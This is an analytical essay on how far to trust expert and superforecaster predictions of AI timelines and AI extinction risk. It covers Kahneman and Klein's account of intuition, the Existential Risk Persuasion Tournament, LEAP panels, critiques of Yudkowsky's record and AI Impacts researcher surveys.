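The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an indirect test of expertise in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors people make in confident judgments, and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain such patterns and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

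Experienced nurses in neonatal wards can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it. Infected babies show similar signs, and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. People who pick stocks or predict distant political events don't have these advantages, though they may feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, and that the same professional may have skill at some tasks and none at others.

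A machine-learning researcher meets both conditions in part of her work. Training runs end within days or months, and errors fall fairly smoothly as models grow, so she can learn what to expect from the next model. But she has never seen a system that surpasses people at everything, and she won't find out for decades whether her estimate for 2060 was accurate. Similarly, safety researchers can quickly check whether a current model deceives its users in a test, but they get no feedback on their estimates of the probability of extinction.

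Economists have long records of growth, employment and the spread of earlier technologies, which help with questions such as how fast firms will adopt a new tool. The same records could mislead them if AI became able to do nearly all work, because no past economy has had such a technology. Superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have had better feedback on their forecasts than anyone. But they earned those records mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years.

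These conditions apply only to intuition, so they don't rule out good long-range forecasts. A forecaster can instead extend a measured trend, which takes arithmetic more than experience. But she still has to judge how long the trend will last, and nobody has had much practice at that.

### Is there a field of AI forecasting?

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) argued that no field of experts was devoted to forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had produced several reports on the question. One report compared AI models with brains, which requires neuroscience, and others drew on growth economics, probability theory and the history of earlier hype, a range of subjects that no job or credential covers.

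Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Researchers have part of the picture, he argued, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting when it will arrive. He also doubted that the subject was suited to being an academic discipline, since estimating the date of transformative AI is more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

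He still thought that waiting decades for such a field to appear and reach a consensus would be unwise, just as it would have been for climate change if emissions had only recently begun to rise. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He also argued that the people best able to refute his view would not bother until more people took it seriously. He accepted the sceptic's complaint that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular.

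The argument about waiting would apply to any sufficiently alarming claim. Karnofsky partly answered this objection by asking readers to search for flaws first, and by pointing out that Open Philanthropy had paid outside specialists to review its main reports. That is more scrutiny than most alarming claims get, but much less than a scientific field provides, since the foundation chose its own reviewers.

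Something like a field of AI forecasting has since appeared. METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight "AI forecasting domain experts" and ten superforecasters. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines and scenarios, now collects forecasts for each year and compares them with the results. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

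Karnofsky's imagined sceptic wanted hundreds or thousands of experts criticizing one another, and a pilot survey of eight people doesn't meet that standard. The more important change is that AI forecasters now learn every year where they went wrong. This satisfies Kahneman and Klein's requirement for feedback when the forecast is about next year's AI, but not when it is about 2060.

### Armstrong and Sotala on past predictions

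People who distrust all AI timelines often rely on *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that could still come true. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggests that the experts knew nothing that helped them predict when it would arrive.

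That last finding came from a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out in 2016 that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person made their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of the entries. According to Grace, they agreed that the finding was an error.

The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. But the dataset consists largely of predictions people chose to make publicly, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has less reason to announce a date. A review that Karnofsky cites found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known predictions of that period. The popular story that AI researchers have always promised success within twenty years is therefore too simple.

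### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Old predictions make poor data because each person answered a different question under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist Philip Tetlock pioneered the study of superforecasters, collected better data in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, along with many shorter-term developments.

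Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. Later they merged superforecaster groups with expert groups so that the two sides could argue before submitting new forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons, and the organizers gave prizes for good ones.

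The organizers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn more by accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. This rewards careful thought if careful people tend to end up near the truth, but it could also reward knowing what one's colleagues think.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in population below 5,000. The groups differed most on AI, for which Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reported the following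 medians.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. A follow-up survey suggests that only a small part of this gap comes from the experts expecting powerful AI sooner. When respondents were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents' medians were 0.225% and 2%. Agreeing on the date would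 therefore have narrowed the gap from a factor of about nine to a factor of six.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers consider this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and ran little risk of being embarrassed by events. Participants also mention more mundane causes. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his notes, by which time he had forgotten the question.

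Forecasters with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower figure, because the top fifth was five people. In addition, superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

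The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One reader of the announcement suggested that specialists willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world might be unusually open to strange ideas.

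### Who was right by 2025?

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The clearest result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

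| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad. The product of these ratios is about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four outcomes were independent. They weren't, because language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise affected all four. The true ratio could be closer to 4 than to 65.

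The results on climate technology make the experts' lead on AI look even less impressive. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which put their forecasts closer to the truth on AI but further from it on these climate technologies. The experts may have foreseen AI progress better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology and AI happened to advance quickly.

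Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subjects were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

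### LEAP and the forecasts of 2026

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Because the surveys are repeated, they can show whether forecasters learn from surprises.

In a panel survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

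A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems that some AI could solve. The experts were still wrong by about five years, but each problem in that section was worth nearly seven percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI that its panel made in April and May 2026. The Institute defined AGI for this survey as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before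 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and expects it in 2047 if it happens.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% (rather than 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because medians of different questions don't multiply exactly. The forecast is also about what panellists will agree on, which may lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after readers noticed an error involving a similar question, where panellists had predicted one another's future answers rather than events.

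The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. Those answers imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026, then take roughly three years to double again. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems as likely that they didn't compare the two answers. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

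The superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have. In 2022 they were the sceptics about AI progress, but by 2026 their median dates for AGI and for the 8-hour task were earlier than the experts' dates. They expected the 8-hour task in 2028. Their average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale, also rose about twice as much as the experts' did in nine months. It looks as if the superforecasters were learning about a subject they had understood less well than the experts.

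### Does accuracy over three years justify trust over fifty?

Short-range scores have so far not shown whose long-range estimates to believe, although the tournament's organizers hoped they would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

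This was predictable, because short-range results can favour one view of extinction over another only if people with those views make different short-range forecasts, and they mostly didn't. The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, and Karger and colleagues likewise found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both gave a benchmark result a 20% chance and it happened, the likelihood ratio between their views would be 1, so the result would favour neither.

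Even if we waited until 2100 and humanity survived, we would learn little about which group had forecast better. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity survives the threat from AI is 99.62%, and the experts' is 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by a ratio of about 8, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

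Forecasts of dates are a better case, because AI has to pass nearer levels of ability before it reaches distant ones. Experts underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in 2022 and again in late 2025, which is a reason to suspect that their date for AGI is also too late. The inference is not very strong, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, and passing tests is a long way from outperforming good professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. It still seems right to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier.

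The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The outcome will be informative about timelines but will provide very little evidence about extinction.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Some people defer more to one person than to a profession. In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought this was frightening people who had not examined the reasons. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that such people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

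Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding an insight that let their AI rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. Garfinkel added that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought still had important gaps.

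Critics objected to how Garfinkel had chosen the list, which he himself called cherry-picked. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 50 bold predictions, each with 80% confidence, will get ten wrong, and a critic could write an essay about any five of those failures. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim.

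A fairer list would include some successes. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether AI would be able to win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at least at 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. A single question can't establish that Yudkowsky is a good forecaster.

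Garfinkel later explained that he had tried to pick the belief guiding Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, which would make the list more informative than five random mistakes. He conceded that the sample was probably biased and that the essay had not done enough to support its claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

The other dispute was about how to interpret Yudkowsky's early predictions. He was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and he has since disowned his writings from that period. He had also described his team's target date as "only a guess". One commenter answered that renouncing a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. Garfinkel stressed that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI. The resemblance matters, but a person who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, and the two sides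 disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had learned from his.

The later examples are harder to use, because Yudkowsky and several people who disputed the criticism of him still think he was right. Someone who accepts his arguments for AI risk will not count his early confidence in them as an error. The exception is his claim about computing power, since the last decade's progress has required enormous amounts of it. Hanson, who had stressed computing power and data, came closer on that point, although Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised an approach to AI that now looks like a dead end.

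Ngo's deeper objection was that calibration is the wrong thing to look for, because we defer to people mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously. He thought few people had done better than Yudkowsky at identifying such ideas. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but replied that this was a separate question from whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight. I think that distinction holds, and a person deciding how worried to be needs the probability. But Garfinkel's argument only weakens the case for deferring to Yudkowsky, and does not show that the risk is small.

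### Mizrahi against all experts

Mizrahi would extend this suspicion to everyone. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion Are Weak Arguments* (2013), he based his low view of expert testimony on studies in which experts barely beat chance or did worse than simple formulas. Tetlock's research on political experts is among the best-known work of this kind.

One objection to Mizrahi is that researchers tend to test experts on hard predictions, such as elections and share prices, where the environment is irregular or the feedback is poor. A study of pundits is weak evidence about whether to believe a chemist who says that a compound is poisonous. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, Mizrahi has applied results from fields where expertise seldom develops to fields where it often does. A weaker objection is that he contradicts himself by trusting the psychologists who ran the studies, since he can answer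 that he relies on their data rather than their word.

This reply defends the chemist better than it defends a forecaster of AGI, who works under the conditions in which experts do badly. The tournament gives Mizrahi some support, since its experts were less accurate than a rule that merely extended the trend. But he leaves out how experts compare with laypeople. The tournament's experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public, and a listener with no forecast of her own may well be choosing between an expert's guess and one like the public's. For questions a few years away, she should probably start with the trend and ask experts why it might not continue.

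### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer's does, or from a well-tested theory. They say neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no evidence that anyone is skilled at judging events of this kind. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

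A finding from the Forecasting Research Institute supports them more strongly than the gap between experts and superforecasters does. In its survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for a percentage. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader pointed out that even an effect of three orders of magnitude would change the whole debate. An effect of that size would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

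The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. If it rejects a costly safety rule, it acts as though the rule would reduce risk too little to justify the cost. A rough range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a programme of security audits would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. In a world of 8 billion people, it would save about 3 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' median and 24 million on the experts'. The audits look worthwhile on either figure, so the government needn't decide which group to believe. Despite their disagreement, both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks.

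Narayanan and Kapoor might accept the audits for other reasons, such as preventing theft and ordinary accidents. The disagreement is over measures that are worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is substantial, and a long pause in AI development may be one. If a pause were justified at a 3% risk but not at 0.38%, the decision would depend on the kind of number they distrust. Their objection is strong in that case, but it applies equally to opponents of a pause who are confident that the risk is below 1%.

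## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

A survey can avoid the main fault of a list of quotations, because the organizers decide whom to ask before they know what anyone thinks. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey in detail. The organizers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading venues for AI research. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

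AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' predicted dates for advanced AI had moved earlier again. The researchers had responded almost two years before publication, so their answers don't reflect the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The 2023 survey was larger.

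### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The 85% of invited researchers who did not answer the 2023 survey might think differently from those who did. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of very advanced AI would be extremely bad (e.g. human extinction). Researchers with this view would make up only half of those invited if they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, just under a third if they were three times as likely, and 12% if they were ten times as likely. A mild response bias could therefore make it false that *most* AI researchers see a risk of 5% or more, but only an extreme bias would make those who do a small minority.

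AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also offered respondents $50, because a pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace points out that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction".

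The researchers also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as academics. People in Asia also responded less often. Respondents who had studied there expected very advanced AI about 11 years sooner than the rest and gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk, so a more representative sample would probably have shown slightly more concern. A few people do refuse because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 for their reasons, 12 replied, and two disliked the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

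Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about the subject, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This largely answers the charge of bias, but it also weakens the survey as expert testimony, because an argument from authority needs people who know the subject, and these respondents had at most heard it come up in conversation a few times. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. They may have learned something that raised their estimates, or they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

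### How AI Impacts combines the answers

Respondents answered each question about dates with three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

They used gamma distributions for the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses at least one of the three points. It also eventually rises to 100%, so it poorly represents the view of anyone who thinks the milestone may never come. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

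An average can also hide how much opinions differ. The combined forecast from the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2027. The same figure could arise if everyone gave it a 10% chance, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest ruled it out. The actual answers varied widely, so the combined forecast is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought.

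### Tasks, jobs and deadlines

AI Impacts asked about two milestones that sound almost identical. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
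|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task was 69 years earlier than the equivalent date for every job. The gap is surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people.

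Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave a much later date for jobs (2116) than for tasks (2047). Only those who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the question about jobs had first considered four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led them to give later dates. The researchers also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come towards human ability. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042, which is much closer to 2047 than to 2116. But one area of AI could reach human level long before machines could do everything.

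The form of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

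This effect is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023, but it cannot explain that shift because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. The changes between surveys are therefore more trustworthy than the dates themselves. A campaigner who wants AI to sound close can quote 2040 from the same researchers a sceptic quotes for 2116.

### How likely do researchers think extinction is?

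In the 2023 survey, every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which the table shortens to "extinction or disempowerment".

| Question | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
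|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the one about AI advances in general. The median for the control question should have been the lower of the two, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The discrepancy is mostly due to respondents' preference for round numbers. Many answered 5% or 10% and few chose anything in between, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question. With samples of this size, chance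 alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten.

Means change less abruptly than medians, but a minority with very high estimates can pull them up. The mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was 9%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, lists both measures for all five outcomes. The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 75%, so the five medians don't form a coherent forecast.

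Respondents who aren't used to small probabilities might also write 5% when they mean something far smaller, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on the public suggests. Grace doubts this, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%.

Many of these researchers were not alarmed. Of them, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. On another question, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

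### "A 10% chance that this technology kills us all"

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited AI Impacts in a November 2026 interview on TVW, a Washington State television channel. According to TVW, he said the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it.

Scher did not say which year or question he meant. In both 2022 and 2023, only the question about losing control had a median of 10%. He may have meant the 2024 survey, but AI Impacts uses almost the same questions every time, so the same doubts about wording would apply.

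If that question is the source, "kills us all" overstates the result. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, so someone could answer 10% while expecting people to survive under the control of machines. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between the two, and mentions some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of it. Scher also quoted the highest of the four medians. A fairer summary would be that the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

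The corrected claim still supports part of Scher's point. People often used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it, and the survey refutes that. It does not show that 10% is accurate or confirm the similar figures from Hinton and Hubinger. Hubinger's figure, which the L.A. Times reported, was for the next decade, whereas the survey's question about control had no deadline. The version with a 100-year deadline had a median of 5%.

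### Would researchers have told us not to worry in 2016?

Some critics distrust appeals to AI researchers because, a few years ago, the same kind of appeal would have counted against concern about AI. A good example is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's 2016 article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which drew on his survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey went to 193 fellows, and Hinton was among those who replied (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). Someone who trusted Etzioni's experts then and Sanders's now would have relied partly on Hinton both times and reached opposite conclusions.

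Many AI researchers already saw some danger in 2016, when the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' survey was 5%. The median was also 5% in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2% from a separate survey in 2019. Optimism declined in AI Impacts' surveys, with the median for an extremely good outcome falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 70%.

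Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed more than their estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, but the dates it cites initially move later. In 2012–13 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's respondents gave roughly a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century, whereas the corresponding date in the 2016 survey was 2061. The two surveys also asked different kinds of people. As Walsh points out, only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and tended to give earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 survey three years later and found that the group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although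 the panel was too small to rule out chance.

The move from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence of a real change of opinion, because the questions and the kind of respondent stayed much the same. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and reliable experts should change their forecasts when they see surprising new evidence. Researchers seem to have been responding to AI's abilities more than to public alarm, although two widely publicized open letters about AI safety also appeared in 2023. If they had absorbed the public mood, we would expect them to have become more afraid as well. But the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability they gave it fell from 14% to 9%.

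Forecasts for nearer milestones moved less, though. Respondents moved 32 of these, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Events in 2023 had the largest effect on the forecasts for which researchers had the least evidence. A forecaster who has already used all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. If each survey brings the dates forward, researchers are reacting too slowly, and anyone who notices this should expect AI somewhat sooner than they do. Panels such as LEAP, which survey the same people repeatedly, can test this better than surveys whose respondents change each time.

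### The Cybernews poll

From 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. Sandle (2026) apparently described the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. He reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, and took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Of those polled, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

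The two groups add up to 55%. Even if Cybernews had chosen researchers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could easily be below half. For a question answered by all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, the margin would be about two points.

A larger sample would not fix the poll's more serious weakness, which is that its recruitment is unclear. Playtech gives no response rate and does not explain how Cybernews found its participants, so readers cannot check whether worried researchers were more likely to take part, a month after Coxon's resignation had filled the news. People could qualify by contributing to any paper on AI or machine learning, including an unreviewed preprint. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since about 23 respondents thought that AGI already existed but only about 20 thought that current methods were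 enough to achieve it.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The 20-point gap between this figure and Cybernews's 55% three years later doesn't measure growth in support for slowing down, because a researcher can feel more hopeful about a slower world without wanting anyone to impose it. Support may well have grown, but measuring the change would require asking the 2023 question again of researchers chosen in the same way.

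## Once the argument is known, does the expert's standing still matter?

A poll shows what researchers believe but not why, though many researchers also publish their reasons. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that once a reader has studied an expert's reasons, the expert's reputation should count for very little.

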